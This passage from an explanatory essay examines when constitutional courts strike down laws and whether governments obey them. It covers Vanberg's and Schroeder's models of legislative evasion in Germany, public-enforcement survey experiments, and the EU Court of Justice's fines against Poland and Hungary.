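This is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Judges who are 70% sure of obedience expect to gain 1 and strike the law down. Judges who are 50% sure expect to lose 1, so they defer and uphold a law they believe is unconstitutional.

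If the judges knew the chance of exposure and how much the majority wanted the policy, they would know whether the majority would obey and would never issue a ruling that it evaded. Evasion like Bavaria's happens when judges misjudge the politics or knowingly take a risk. The judges in this example would accept up to a 40% risk of evasion.

The majority can also look ahead when it writes the law. Suppose it would have to obey a ruling, and that losing in court costs it 5 in embarrassment and wasted time. It could instead pass a milder law that is worth only 6 but that the court would certainly accept. If *q* is the chance of defeat, the full version is worth

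10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 10 − 15*q*

This falls below 6 when *q* exceeds 4/15, or about 27%. The majority will then weaken its own bill before the court has done anything. Political scientists call this self-restraint autolimitation, and Hamilton expected judges to influence legislators in this way. A majority that expects to get away with evasion has much less reason to hold back.

Hönnige and Gschwend's (2010) review of research on Germany's constitutional court, *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht im politischen System der BRD*, found that the evidence for self-restraint came mostly from small case studies. Many scholars had nevertheless concluded that constitutional courts were gaining unchecked power over parliaments. One of them, Alec Stone Sweet, declared parliamentary sovereignty in Europe dead.

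Schroeder interviewed former members of the Bundestag and the federal government between 2017 and 2019. They confirmed that they studied earlier rulings and listened to expert witnesses to judge whether the court would uphold a law. But one senior lawmaker thought that a politician who took no risks would have little room to make policy, and added that judges who wanted to go into politics should run for parliament. Lawmakers evidently anticipate the court's rulings, but some still risk having a law struck down.

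Hönnige and Gschwend report that the German court has objected to about 5% of the laws passed by the federal parliament. That figure could be low because legislators avoid passing laws the court might reject, or because judges defer to the legislature. A better test for deference is whether the court rules differently on challenged laws when the public is more likely to notice if the legislature evades a ruling.

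### Vanberg's tests on German decisions

Vanberg ran this test on the German court's decisions. According to Hüller (2014), in *Sind Bundesverfassungsrichter ‚rationale Trottel’?* ("Are Federal Constitutional Court Judges 'Rational Fools'?"), Vanberg concentrated on transparency because public support for the court is almost always high. Because that support barely changes, it cannot explain why the court strikes down some laws but not others.

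Vanberg took his three main measures largely from the court's own records. He treated an oral hearing as a sign of public attention, and critical statements about the law from interest groups as a sign of outside support for striking it down. He judged whether a case was complex by its policy area, treating taxation and civil service pensions as always complex, and family law and disputes between institutions as never complex.

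His chapter *From the Inside Looking out* reports that the results were "overwhelmingly consistent" with his prediction. The court was considerably more likely to strike down a law when public awareness was high, when the court had outside support, and when the subject was simple enough for people to notice an evasion. Hönnige and Gschwend add that, in Vanberg's account, governments evade rulings mainly when the subject is obscure and public opinion favors them.

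Vanberg also interviewed judges of the court and members of the Bundestag. His theory assumes that both groups make deliberate choices based on what they expect from each other, so their beliefs are relevant evidence. Interviews can show whether judges think about evasion, which voting patterns cannot. But judges might be reluctant to admit that they had upheld a law because they were afraid of parliament.

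Vanberg's measures are fairly crude. Hüller objects that he counted a law as struck down even if the court rejected only part of it. In the ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, for example, the parts the court rejected were minor compared with those it accepted. A court that upholds the core of a law and removes a detail may well be deferring to the government, but Vanberg would count the ruling as a government defeat.

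Judges also have some control over oral hearings. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) point out that courts can manage transparency by how they write their opinions and press releases. If judges who already intend to strike down a law hold a hearing to attract attention, the hearing does not make them bolder. They would still be acting strategically, as Vanberg thinks, but his figures would overstate how much outside attention affects them.

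### Are the judges opportunists?

Hüller accepts that Vanberg found a real statistical pattern. He rejects what he takes to be Vanberg's explanation, that the judges are opportunists who enforce the constitution only when the public supports them. He thinks each of the main findings can be explained at least as well without appealing to fear of evasion.

| The court strikes down more laws when | Vanberg's explanation | Hüller's explanation |
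|---|---|---|
| it holds an oral hearing | The public is watching, so evasion is risky | Plaintiffs with weak cases are more willing to skip the hearing |
| interest groups criticize the law | The court has allies | A law that attracts constitutional criticism is more likely to have constitutional flaws |
| the subject is simple | Evasion is easy to notice | Judges are surer of what the constitution requires |

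Hüller is most convincing about interest groups. Their statements are legal arguments addressed to the court, and good legal arguments should persuade judges whether or not anyone else reads them. His explanation of the hearings depends on a rule that lets the court skip a hearing only if all parties agree. An opposition party that expects to win has good reason to insist on a hearing, because it wants the public to see the government lose.

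It is harder to settle whether complexity helps a legislature evade a ruling. Hüller argues that journalists and opposition politicians are good at explaining complicated matters to the public, so complexity should not hide an evasion for long. If even they can't understand a subject, the judges may also be unsure, which gives them a respectable reason to side with an elected parliament. But Hüller's argument holds only if somebody wants to expose the evasion. In the party finance case, most of the people who understood the new formula belonged to parties that profited from it.

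Hüller also distinguishes public attention from public support. If most people like a law, publicity should make strategic judges more careful about striking it down, whereas Vanberg predicts that attention makes them bolder. Vanberg's own crucifix case supports Hüller. The case drew a great deal of attention, but this helped Bavaria, and the judges retreated in a press release.

Hüller also objects that many rulings leave parliament little room to evade them. The German court can suspend a law while it decides a case. After striking the law down, it can bring back the previous law or write temporary rules itself, and a statute lets it specify who must carry out its decision and how. Parliament also has its own reasons to obey some rulings. If it had not passed a valid election law before the 2013 election, people could have challenged the result. Hüller includes party finance rulings here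 too, but they are a poor example given what parliament did in 1994.

This objection suggests a way to test the two explanations. If judges hold back on tax law because they fear evasion, they should do so mainly when parliament would have to write a new law, but if they hold back because tax law is difficult, they should do so just as often when their ruling would take effect by itself. Vanberg's measures do not separate these two kinds of ruling. Hüller also suggests measuring attention from news coverage before the ruling, including whether that coverage favored the law, so that nothing the court or the parties did in the case could affect the measure.

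The word "opportunist" is too harsh even if Vanberg is right. Vanberg does not deny that legal arguments and judges' own policy views influence their decisions. A judge who upholds one bad law so that the government will keep obeying the court may be protecting people who will need the court later. The decision is still a serious problem for whoever lost the case, and the judge cannot openly give the real reason for it.

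### Schroeder on lawmakers who ignore warnings

Schroeder changed Vanberg's assumption that all majorities lose the same amount by evading a ruling. In Schroeder's model, some lawmakers want a policy enough to evade any ruling against it, while others would comply. Only the lawmakers know which type they are, and only the court knows whether it considers the policy unconstitutional, though lawmakers can estimate this from earlier rulings and expert advice.

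The court loses *a* if an unconstitutional policy stays in force and a further *k* if it strikes the policy down and the lawmakers evade. It therefore strikes down such a policy only if it thinks the chance of facing an evader is no more than

*a* / (*a* + *k*)

With *a* = 4 and *k* = 6, this is 40%, which is equivalent to the 60% chance of obedience required in the earlier illustration.

The game then has three possible outcomes:

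- If the court thinks evaders are more common than this threshold, it upholds everything. Lawmakers pass whatever they like, and the court stops being a check.
- If evaders are rare and the policy is probably constitutional, all lawmakers pass it. Their decision tells the court nothing about them, and the court strikes down whatever it finds unconstitutional.
- If evaders are rare but the policy is probably unconstitutional, evaders still pass it, while compliant lawmakers often give it up. Passing the policy therefore makes the court more suspicious that it faces an evader.

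For an example of the last outcome, suppose that *a* and *k* are unchanged and 20 of every 100 lawmakers are evaders. All 20 pass the doubtful policy. In Schroeder's equilibrium, 30 of the 80 compliant lawmakers also pass it, hoping that the court will mistake them for evaders. The court faces 50 policies, 20 of them from evaders, so the chance of evasion has risen from 20% to 40%, the point at which striking down and upholding are equally good for the court. It lets some unconstitutional policies stand, so lawmakers gain something by ignoring legal advice, because doing so makes them look like evaders.

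Schroeder tested this on 417 provisions that had been challenged in court, from 275 federal laws the Bundestag adopted between 1977 and 2015. The court struck down 213 of the provisions, or 51%. That share is weak evidence of the court's boldness, because people are more likely to bring cases they think they can win.

To find out which provisions lawmakers had reason to doubt, he searched the final debates and written voting statements for members who called a provision unconstitutional. Opposition members did so for 102 provisions, and members of the governing parties for 34. He considers warnings from the governing parties more credible because their members seldom publicly accuse their allies of violating the constitution.

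The court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike down a provision when only the opposition had objected to it than when nobody had. When members of the governing parties had objected too, the court was about 21 points less likely to strike it down than when only the opposition had objected. The court was therefore less likely to strike down a provision that both sides had called unconstitutional than one that nobody had criticized.

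This counts somewhat against Hüller's view that judges hold back when the law is unclear. If even the government's own members think a provision is unconstitutional, the judges should usually find it easier to strike down. But a governing coalition might also split because the constitutional question is hard.

The drop is also larger than Schroeder's model implies. In the model, as policies become more doubtful, the court strikes down a smaller share of unconstitutional policies, but more of the policies it reviews are unconstitutional. These effects cancel out exactly, so the share of all policies that the court strikes down should stay level past the point at which compliant lawmakers begin to hold back. The estimates are too uncertain to give this difference much weight. In one of Schroeder's two main regressions, the likely range for the effect of government members' warnings included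 zero.

The 34 provisions may be unusual in other ways. Members of the governing parties raised concerns about asylum restrictions in the early 1990s, counterterrorism powers after the bombings in Madrid and London, and financial aid to other countries during the euro crisis. Judges might defer to the government in an emergency because they think it understands the situation better, even if they don't expect anyone to disobey them. In another case, more than 100 coalition members objected to limits on claims for property seized in eastern Germany, and the court upheld the limits. Those members may have been wrong about the constitution, or they may have been speaking for voters who had claims.

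A threat to evade should also matter most while the lawmakers who made it are still in power. There were only 18 instances in which the coalition that had ignored its own members' warnings still governed when the court ruled. Schroeder found signs that the effect was stronger in these cases and that it faded with time, but he had too little data to be confident of either.

His opening example does not fit the prediction. In December 2008 the Bundestag let federal police secretly monitor suspects' online activity, although the court had struck down nearly identical provisions in a state law earlier that year and constitutional lawyers had warned that the federal law would fail too. *Signalling non-compliance threats*, an earlier version of the article, reports that in 2016 the court found several of the law's provisions unconstitutional and told parliament to write new ones. Parliament did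 so, and by June 2017 legal scholars were complaining that the new law complied with the ruling in name only.

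## Evidence on whether the public enforces court rulings

Vanberg's and Schroeder's German data can show what judges and lawmakers expected of the public, but not whether voters would have punished a legislature for evading a ruling. There is good reason to doubt that they would, because a government often has the support of about half of the voters, and many of them may like the policy more than the court that struck it down.

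### Why citizens might defend a court

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A government can survive resistance from one group but not from every group at once, so each group's willingness to resist depends on what it expects the others to do.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Weingast. Suppose a government takes something worth 3 from each of two groups. Resisting costs a group 1, and the government gives way only if both groups resist. If one group thinks the other will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth

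3*p* − 1

Resisting has a positive expected payoff for a group only if *p*, the chance that the other group also resists, is above one third. When people disagree about whether the government has broken the constitution, each group may put that chance at 20%, so neither resists, although together they would win. A well-publicized ruling can change this, because everyone learns at the same moment that the government has crossed a limit and knows that the others have heard it too. If the ruling raises *p* to 60%, resisting is worth 0.8 to each group. On this account, a ruling could work even if few people found the judges' reasoning persuasive, as long as they expected others to act on it.

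Weingast also saw that citizens' interests differ, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose the government takes 3 from one group and gives 1 to the other. The victims are sure to resist, but they need the favored group's help. If the favored group joins them, it pays 1 and loses its gift. If it stays out, it keeps the gift but may become the next victim, with probability *r*. Joining is better only if

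−1 > 1 − 3*r*

so *r* must be above two thirds. A ruling can settle whether the government broke the rules, but it gives the favored group little reason to fear being next. People who support the governing party and expect it to stay in power are in much the same position.

People also need to think the court is worth defending. The political scientist Clifford Carrubba modeled in 2009 how courts acquire this support in federal and international systems. In his model, governments set up a court because each gains if the others keep a shared agreement. At first the public has no particular attachment to the court, so governments obey a ruling only when they value the agreement more than they dislike the ruling. If people come to see that the court's rulings benefit them, they become willing to punish a government that disobeys, and the court can then win cases it would once have lost.

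The German and French constitutional courts fit this account fairly well. Germans have long been able to bring complaints to their court, while the French could not challenge a law before their Constitutional Council until 2010. *No Public, No Power?* (Sternberg, 2019) analyzes surveys in which 50% of Germans had high or very high trust in their court, compared with 28% of the French. But the French may also distrust the Council because politicians choose its members with hardly any restrictions.

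### How judges attract attention

If judges depend on the public, they should try to attract its attention when they expect resistance. Krehbiel (2016), in *The Politics of Judicial Procedures*, tested this on 613 proceedings in which the German court's judges could choose whether to hold a public hearing. He treated a government's written defense of the challenged law as a sign that it might resist a ruling, since governments write these defenses for laws they care about. He concluded that the judges use hearings to make the public aware of cases in which they doubt that the government will comply. Sternberg reports that in later work Krehbiel also found that the judges timed decisions according to how soon the next election was.

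A government's brief is an ambiguous sign, though, because governments defend important laws, and judges might hold hearings on important laws even if nobody would disobey their rulings.

Hearings at least seem to attract the press. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), in *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, studied 202 decisions by the German court's two senates between 2009 and 2017, and checked whether any of 36 newspapers had reported on each within 100 days. Their estimates imply that the odds of coverage were about ten times as high after a hearing, though probably partly because the court holds hearings in cases that were already newsworthy.

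They also measured how hard the decisions were to read, using a standard score for German text:

180 − (words per sentence) − 58.5 × (syllables per word)

The judges were more likely to add a press release when the court's legal reasoning was hard to read. On the readability scale, higher scores mean easier reading, and a text with 20 words per sentence and 2.2 syllables per word scores about 31. The legal reasoning averaged 27. The estimated chance of a release was about 95% for a decision that scored 20 and 70% for one that scored 40. The releases seem intended to reach people who would never read the decision, but they averaged 33, only slightly easier than the reasoning.

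To the researchers' surprise, newspapers were more likely to cover a decision if its press release was hard to read. Engst and colleagues suggest that journalists may be explaining what the court has explained badly. Another possible explanation is that the most important cases are also the most complicated.

Newspapers covered only 73 of the 202 decisions in this study, which may be its most informative result for Vanberg's theory. These were the senates' decisions on the merits, not routine ones, and the count includes only news of the ruling itself. Parliament often responds a year or more later, when even fewer people are likely to be watching, so a legislature that wants to evade a ruling can often expect nobody to notice.

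Mexico's Supreme Court also sought publicity. In the summer of 2000 it decided a dispute between President Ernesto Zedillo and the Chamber of Deputies over the government's rescue of failing banks. It ordered Zedillo to hand over bank records and publicized the decision. Staton (2010) uses the case to introduce his analysis of publicity and obedience in *Decisions, Case Promotion, and Compliance*. His earlier working paper, *When Judges Go Public*, analyzed the Court's constitutional rulings and which of them it chose to announce to the national media. He reasoned that judges should care most about what citizens hear when the court overrules elected officials. According to Sternberg's summary, he found evidence that the Court used press releases strategically to make the public aware of its decisions.

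Publicity did not protect the Mexican Court from lawful attack. In September 2024 the governing coalition, which had just won an election by a large margin, amended the constitution so that voters would elect the country's judges. Only about 13% of voters took part in the first such election, in June 2025. Another change ended "general effects", which had let a constitutional ruling protect people who had not sued. José María Lujambio covers this change in a chapter of *The Judicial Storm* (2025), a volume on the reform.

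### Costa Rica's published monitoring

A study from Costa Rica comes closer to measuring whether attention gets orders carried out than the studies of hearings and press releases, which concern what judges do to attract it. Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber, or Sala IV, hears many everyday complaints against public agencies. In November 2006, for example, Eduardo Vargas, who uses a wheelchair, sued because he could not get into museums without help. In March 2007 the chamber ordered the Ministry of Culture to make all its museums accessible. Almost four years later, The Tico Times' *Sala IV rulings not being enforced* (2011) used his case as an example of an order that officials had not carried out.

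Staton points out in *A Monitoring Mechanism for Constitutional Decisions in Costa Rica* that most research on compliance focuses on famous political cases and ignores the less prominent ones that fill most of the docket in many countries. Costa Rica's constitutional chamber began to track what happened to its orders, with help from a research program called State of the Nation, and announced this at a press conference. In *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring*, Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell (2013) compared orders the chamber issued just before and just after the press conference. Officials took roughly two months less to carry out the orders issued after it.

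The comparison is a good one because orders issued so close together should have differed little in other ways. It may understate the effect, because many of the earlier orders were presumably still pending on the day of the press conference, and officials could have carried those out faster too.

It is less clear that voters played much part, since hardly anyone would change their vote over one museum ramp or one delayed hospital appointment. Officials may have worried about embarrassing a minister, or about prosecution, since disobeying such an order is a crime in Costa Rica and better records make the crime easier to prove. Many officials had probably been slow rather than defiant, and a deadline that someone checks can be enough to make slow officials comply. The result is encouraging for courts that need routine help from a bureaucracy, but weak evidence about a government determined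 to resist. Jorge Vargas Cullell, one of the study's authors, told The Tico Times that no country had a compliance rate of 100 percent.

In 2014 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of the inheritance tax and gave parliament a deadline for a new law. When parliament missed it, the presiding judge of the panel responsible announced in an open letter that the court would take up the matter again, and the government hastily produced a law. Sternberg counts this as a case where the threat worked. But the court could have imposed its own rules, so politicians may have feared the judges more than the public.

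### Popular and unpopular courts

Sternberg doubted that courts in general have the steady public support that Vanberg could take for granted in Germany, so he compared Germany with France. He ran the same experiment in national surveys in both countries, with about 2,900 participants in Germany and 2,700 in France. Respondents read about an invented law that would let armed private guards search students and their lockers. A control group read only about the law, while the others also read that either the constitutional court or an expert body approved or disapproved of it.

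| | Control group | Court approves | Court disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans who agree with the law | 34% | 39% | about 29% |
| Germans who disagree with it | 57% | 52% | 63% |

The court's opinion had no detectable effect in France, but in Germany it swayed even people with strong views on the law. Supporters of the far-right AfD mostly liked the law, but they were about 15 percentage points more likely to oppose it after reading that the court disapproved.

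Sternberg attributes the difference between the countries to trust in the courts. That is plausible, since within France, people who trusted the Council highly were about 12 points more likely to side with it against the law than people who did not trust it at all. But the French estimates pointed in the same direction as the German ones, so the Council may have had an effect that was too small to detect. The experiment measured whether people take a court's side on a policy, and people who do may still not vote against a government that ignores the court.

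Sternberg then tested whether judges themselves act as if public support matters, using a model that Staton and Vanberg published in 2008. Evasion is easier to spot when a court's order is specific than when it is vague. In 1968, for example, the German court told parliament to subsidize every party with at least 0.5% of the vote, and anyone could check whether it had. In 1980 the court found the taxation of civil servants' pensions unequal but left the remedy to parliament. Parliament did nothing, and twelve years later the court held that the delay was not unreasonable. According to the model, a popular court that faces a hostile government should be specific, because the public may punish the government for evasion. An unpopular court should be vague, so that fewer people see the government ignore it.

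To measure vagueness, Sternberg trained a program to recognize sentences that leave parliament a free hand and applied it to 372 German decisions. For 558 French decisions, he counted vague words using a dictionary built for the purpose. He then compared judges politically close to the government with those far from it in cases where the government had defended its law. Judges farther from the government used a smaller share of vague sentences in Germany (0.14 percentage points lower, against an average of 0.19%) and a larger share of vague words in France (0.24 points higher, against an average of 0.42%).

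These results match the model, but the French one may be weak evidence for it. French decisions became vaguer with political distance in general, which the model does not predict, so the pattern in risky cases could have the same unknown cause. Sternberg's two examples of very vague French decisions both upheld the law, which left parliament with no order to evade. His dictionary may measure deference as much as vagueness.

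Publicity can even harm an unpopular court. In *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts*, Krehbiel (2021) argues that when voters dislike a court, their attention puts electoral pressure on the government to defy it.

American justices seem to watch for signs that they are losing support. In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, Tom Clark (2009) collected the bills that members of Congress introduced to curb the Supreme Court between 1877 and 2006. He found that the Court struck down fewer federal laws when Congress was more hostile. Very few of these bills become law, but Clark, who also interviewed justices and former clerks, thinks the justices treat them as a sign of public discontent, which could explain why the Court might respond to them. But the Court may have provoked the bills by striking down the laws it objected to most, and it might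 then have struck down fewer afterward in any case.

A court's general popularity also may not help when the winner of a case is unpopular. In March 2018 the German court ordered the city of Wetzlar to let the far-right National Democratic Party hold a campaign event in the city hall. The city refused, and the event did not take place there. The court condemned the refusal in an unusually sharp press release, and the city said it had misunderstood how binding the order was. The judges could only encourage the authorities that supervise the city to make sure it obeyed in future. The court was one of the most trusted in Europe and had publicized the city's open defiance, but few voters wanted to punish a city for keeping out extremists. Like Weingast's favored group, they did not expect to be the next ones denied their rights.

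### What people say they would do

Survey experiments since 2020 have tested more directly whether people punish leaders who disobey courts. The largest set, reported in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson 2025), covers the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. The experiments began in spring 2020 and used pandemic scenarios in which leaders imposed lockdowns or approved vaccines. Some respondents read that a court had cleared the leader's action, and others that the leader had acted against the court.

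A study of the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland concludes that a ruling can turn citizens against a leader who ignores it, but only if they regard the court as independent. Courts in the United States and Germany could turn the public against a leader in this way. Courts in Hungary and Poland could not, and by the time of the study the governing parties there had brought the constitutional courts largely under political control. Public enforcement may therefore fail when it is most needed, because a government that intends to disobey a court has every reason to damage the court's independence first. Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of independence from the effects of other differences between them.

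In a later experiment, the researchers varied whether the leader belonged to the respondent's own party. The Niskanen Center's *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, which introduces an interview with them, summarizes their finding as "partisanship does not seem to interfere".

Other American experiments are much less encouraging. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery reports that people became more willing to accept disobedience after reading that a leader of their own party was offended by recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. They were also more likely to vote for a candidate who ignored a decision that had hurt their party, whereas in Vanberg's model disobedience can only lose votes.

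An experiment by Driscoll and Nelson falls in between. Americans were less willing to let politicians strip power from a court than from an executive agency, but this difference faded when the politician belonged to their own party. People may find it easier to condemn a politician for disobeying a court than for taking away its powers by law.

The disagreement may come from what respondents read. In *Executives Strike Back*, they read either a leader's claim that the Court had wronged their side or news that a decision had harmed their party. Pandemic rules also divided the parties, but a scenario about vaccines does not by itself present the court as an enemy. Presidents who defy courts usually say that the judges are biased, and their supporters hear this along with the ruling. The more pessimistic experiments are therefore probably closer to real confrontations, including the current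 disputes over disobedience in the United States.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked a national sample to choose between pairs of invented candidates. Some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. These candidates lost a little over a tenth of their votes on average, and strong partisans were the least likely to switch away from them.

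A tenth is enough to matter in a close race. A candidate with 52% of the vote loses if about 4% of their supporters switch to the opponent, while a candidate with 60% loses only if about 17% do. Opponents of the government cannot add to the penalty, because they were going to vote against it anyway. A court's protection therefore depends on a fairly small number of people who would otherwise support the government, and on how much the government needs their votes.

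### What voters do at elections

Survey respondents lose nothing by rejecting an invented candidate. In a real election, voters also care about taxes and jobs, and they may have forgotten the ruling or never heard of it.

Graham and Svolik studied a real election that worked almost like an experiment, though it did not involve a court. On the evening before Montana's special election for Congress in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most voters had already voted by mail, so they could compare those votes with the ones cast the next day. Gianforte lost some support in politically mixed precincts, but voters in strongly Republican precincts largely stayed loyal to their party, and he won.

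Elections that followed open resistance to courts are harder to interpret because so much else was happening, but they give little sign that voters automatically punish resistance. Governor Orval Faubus won re-election in 1958, the year he closed Little Rock's high schools, and three more times after that. Bavaria's governing party won 52.8% of the vote in 1994, the year before it promised to keep crucifixes in classrooms, and 52.9% at the next state election in 1998. Both governments resisted rulings that most of their voters disliked, so to punish them, voters would have had to value the court's authority above their own opinion of the case.

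Poland is a harder test, because the dispute was about the courts themselves. After the Law and Justice party took office in 2015, it kept reshaping the judiciary even after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. Many thousands of people protested, but the party raised its share of the vote from 37.6% to 43.6% in 2019. It lost its majority in 2023, when its opponents promised to restore independent courts but also campaigned heavily on abortion, the cost of living and relations with the European Union. If Polish voters did punish the party for its treatment of the courts, they took eight years to do it, and by then the party had filled the tribunal with judges it had chosen.

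## The European Court of Justice, which can impose fines

Poland's Law and Justice party could fill the country's constitutional court, but not the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The European Court of Justice is the European Union's highest court and can fine member states. It has no police or treasury, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, regularly pays national governments and can subtract a fine from those payments.

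In Vanberg's model, the chance that voters will notice deters a government from evading a ruling. A fine costs the government money even if they don't notice. In the earlier illustration, a policy was worth 10 and the loss from exposed evasion was 30, so the government obeyed only if the chance of exposure was above one third. A fine of 4 that is certain to be imposed lowers that threshold to (10 − 4)/30, or 20%. A fine above 10 would be enough even if voters had no chance of noticing. But a government that values the policy at 50 could pay a fine of that size and keep the policy.

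### From a ruling to a deduction

The ordinary route to a fine takes two lawsuits:

1. The Commission, or another member state, sues a government for breaking EU law. If the Court agrees, it declares the breach, and the government must comply without delay. It usually pays nothing at this stage.
2. If the Commission thinks the government has not complied, it may sue again and propose a penalty.
3. The Court decides whether to impose a lump sum, a recurring payment or both. It also sets the amount, and it can go well above what the Commission proposed, as it did with Hungary.
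4. The Commission asks for the money. If the government doesn't pay, the Commission sends a formal notice and adds interest.
5. If the government still doesn't pay, the Commission deducts the debt from money the EU owes it.

When the Court has ordered a government to suspend a law while a case is pending, it can fine the government for disobeying without waiting for a second lawsuit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-204/21 R* (2021), the Commission named no figure when it asked for a fine on Poland. The Court's vice-president chose €1 million a day, citing the circumstances of the case and Poland's ability to pay. Such a fine stops when the Court delivers its final judgment, even if the government still has not complied.

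*Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the General Court, the EU's lower court, shows how the Commission collected the fines. Poland owed €60 million for the 60 days from August 30 to October 28, 2022. With interest, the debt came to €60,270,027.40, which the Commission deducted from farm subsidies that the EU owed Poland.

The Commission cannot reduce a fine that the Court has ordered. Poland argued that it should have paid only half the fine for a period in which it had mostly complied, but the General Court dismissed its claims. The Court's press office explained in *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) that letting the Commission adjust the sum would have undermined the authority of the order that set it.

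The Court still depends heavily on the Commission, which chooses whether to bring the second lawsuit and is the first to decide whether a government has complied. A government that disagrees can go back to the Court. But if the Commission is too easily satisfied, the people whose rights the ruling protected have no direct way to make it keep collecting the fines.

Collecting a fine also does not make a government obey. In September 2021 the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to dig coal at Turów, near the Czech border. According to Genicot, the government replied that the mine would keep operating. It was still operating when the Polish and Czech governments settled the dispute in February 2022. The Commission deducted that fine too, and *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) reports that the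 General Court upheld the deduction.

### Did the Court defer before it could fine?

The Court received the power to fine in 1993 and first used it in 2000, against Greece. Political scientists have argued about whether it deferred to governments before then.

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, analyzed the Court's rulings from 1987 to 1997. They measured governments' preferences using the written arguments that governments can send the Court, even in cases to which they are not parties. They considered two threats to a ruling: one government might disobey it, especially if others sympathized with that government, or governments might together override it by changing the law. They found that governments' preferences had a "systematic and substantively important impact" on the Court's decisions.

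In 2012 Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalyzed the same data and disagreed, concluding that the threat of override was not credible. Every member state must agree to undo the Court's reading of an EU treaty, so one government that likes the ruling can block the change. They added that even when governments did try to nullify a controversial ruling, the Court kept ruling in the same direction.

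They also argued that disobedience prompts legal action. When a government ignores EU law, the people it harms can sue in their own country's courts. National judges can ask the European Court what the law requires and then apply the answer. A government may find its own judges harder to ignore than a court in Luxembourg.

The dispute was also about two theories of European integration. Intergovernmentalists think national governments control how far integration goes, while neofunctionalists think litigants, judges and EU officials push it further than governments intended. Stone Sweet and Brunell wrote that neofunctionalism won "in a landslide." Carrubba and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that the data did not support this.

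Stone Sweet and Brunell have the stronger argument about treaty rulings, because judges have little reason to fear an override that needs unanimous support. But this does not explain the correlation that Carrubba and colleagues found. It might have arisen because governments sent the Court good legal arguments, as Hüller thinks interest groups did in Germany. One way to test this would be to compare rulings that governments could override by a qualified majority with those they could override only unanimously. If the judges feared override, governments' views should have mattered more in the first group, whereas good arguments should have worked equally well in both. Later researchers have often sided with Carrubba. *Tending the bar*, a conference paper on how the Court assigns cases to judges, cites his study and a 2016 study by Larsson and Naurin as evidence that even this highly independent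 court moderates its rulings.

### Poland's disciplinary chamber

Stone Sweet and Brunell's argument depends on national judges being free to apply EU law, and Law and Justice had begun to punish judges who did so. It had given a new Disciplinary Chamber of Poland's Supreme Court power over other judges' careers. A law that took effect in February 2020 also let the authorities discipline judges for examining whether a Polish court met the EU's standards of independence.

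The Commission sued in April 2021, and on July 14 the Court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's powers over judges and parts of the new law. The head of the Supreme Court took some steps, but let the chamber's members decide whether to continue pending cases. When the Court imposed the fine that October, the Polish campaign group Wolne Sądy wrote in *One million euro a day penalty for Poland* that the chamber was still hearing cases and that two judges it named were still barred from working.

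The daily fine began on November 3, 2021. Poland refused to pay, citing a ruling by its own Constitutional Tribunal that the European Court had exceeded its powers. On June 9, 2022, parliament passed a law abolishing the chamber from July 15. A new chamber took over the disciplinary cases, and the president chose its judges from a group drawn by lot. The government kept both the politically chosen council that nominates judges and other parts of the 2020 law.

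In April 2023 the Court found that Poland had carried out its order "to a significant degree" and halved the daily fine. On June 5 it ruled against Poland in the main case, and the fine ended although Poland had not fully complied. Calculated from these dates, the daily fines total about €557 million. Szłapka, a minister in the next government, put the total at €500 million, according to Polskie Radio, and said that each Law and Justice legislator who had voted for the chamber was responsible for about €2 million of it.

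Poland had much more money at stake in the EU's pandemic recovery fund, from which it was due €35.4 billion in grants and loans. The Commission approved the plan on June 1, 2022, on condition that Poland replace the chamber and meet other requirements on judges. A fine of €1 million a day would take 97 years to reach €35.4 billion. Because a government may still get withheld money later, the cost of delay is a fairer comparison. At 5% interest, waiting a year for the €23.9 billion in grants would cost about €1.2 billion, more than three times a year of fines.

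Parliament passed the law abolishing the chamber eight days after the Commission approved the plan. The president had proposed the bill in February, when the fine had already been running for three months, so the dates don't show how much the fine and the withheld funds each contributed. A later bill is clearer evidence of the funds' influence. In January 2023 the Law and Justice majority voted to move judges' disciplinary cases to a different court, openly aiming to release the recovery money. President Andrzej Duda sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal, which blocked it.

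The 2023 election brought Donald Tusk's government to power that December. It wanted to comply and presented a plan to restore judicial independence, but it could not change the law on its own. In February 2024, before parliament had passed the main reforms, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, including regional development money. President Duda then held up a bill to change how the council that nominates judges is chosen. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025, also had Law and Justice's support and can veto bills.

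Poland's new government did not want to pay the fine either. When the General Court upheld about €320 million of the deductions in February 2025, the government blamed its predecessor but said it planned to appeal, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government* (2025).

### Hungary's asylum rules

The Court ruled against Hungary's asylum system in December 2020. After an earlier ruling that year, Viktor Orbán's government had already closed the fenced camps at the Serbian border where it held asylum seekers. It then required most people to state their wish for asylum at a Hungarian embassy abroad before they could apply, which kept nearly everyone out.

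It also continued its "pushbacks." Bódog (2026), in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*, describes them, citing the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. Since 2017, police anywhere in Hungary have taken foreigners without legal status to the Serbian border without examining their cases individually or letting them appeal. They could do this even to someone who had arrived by air.

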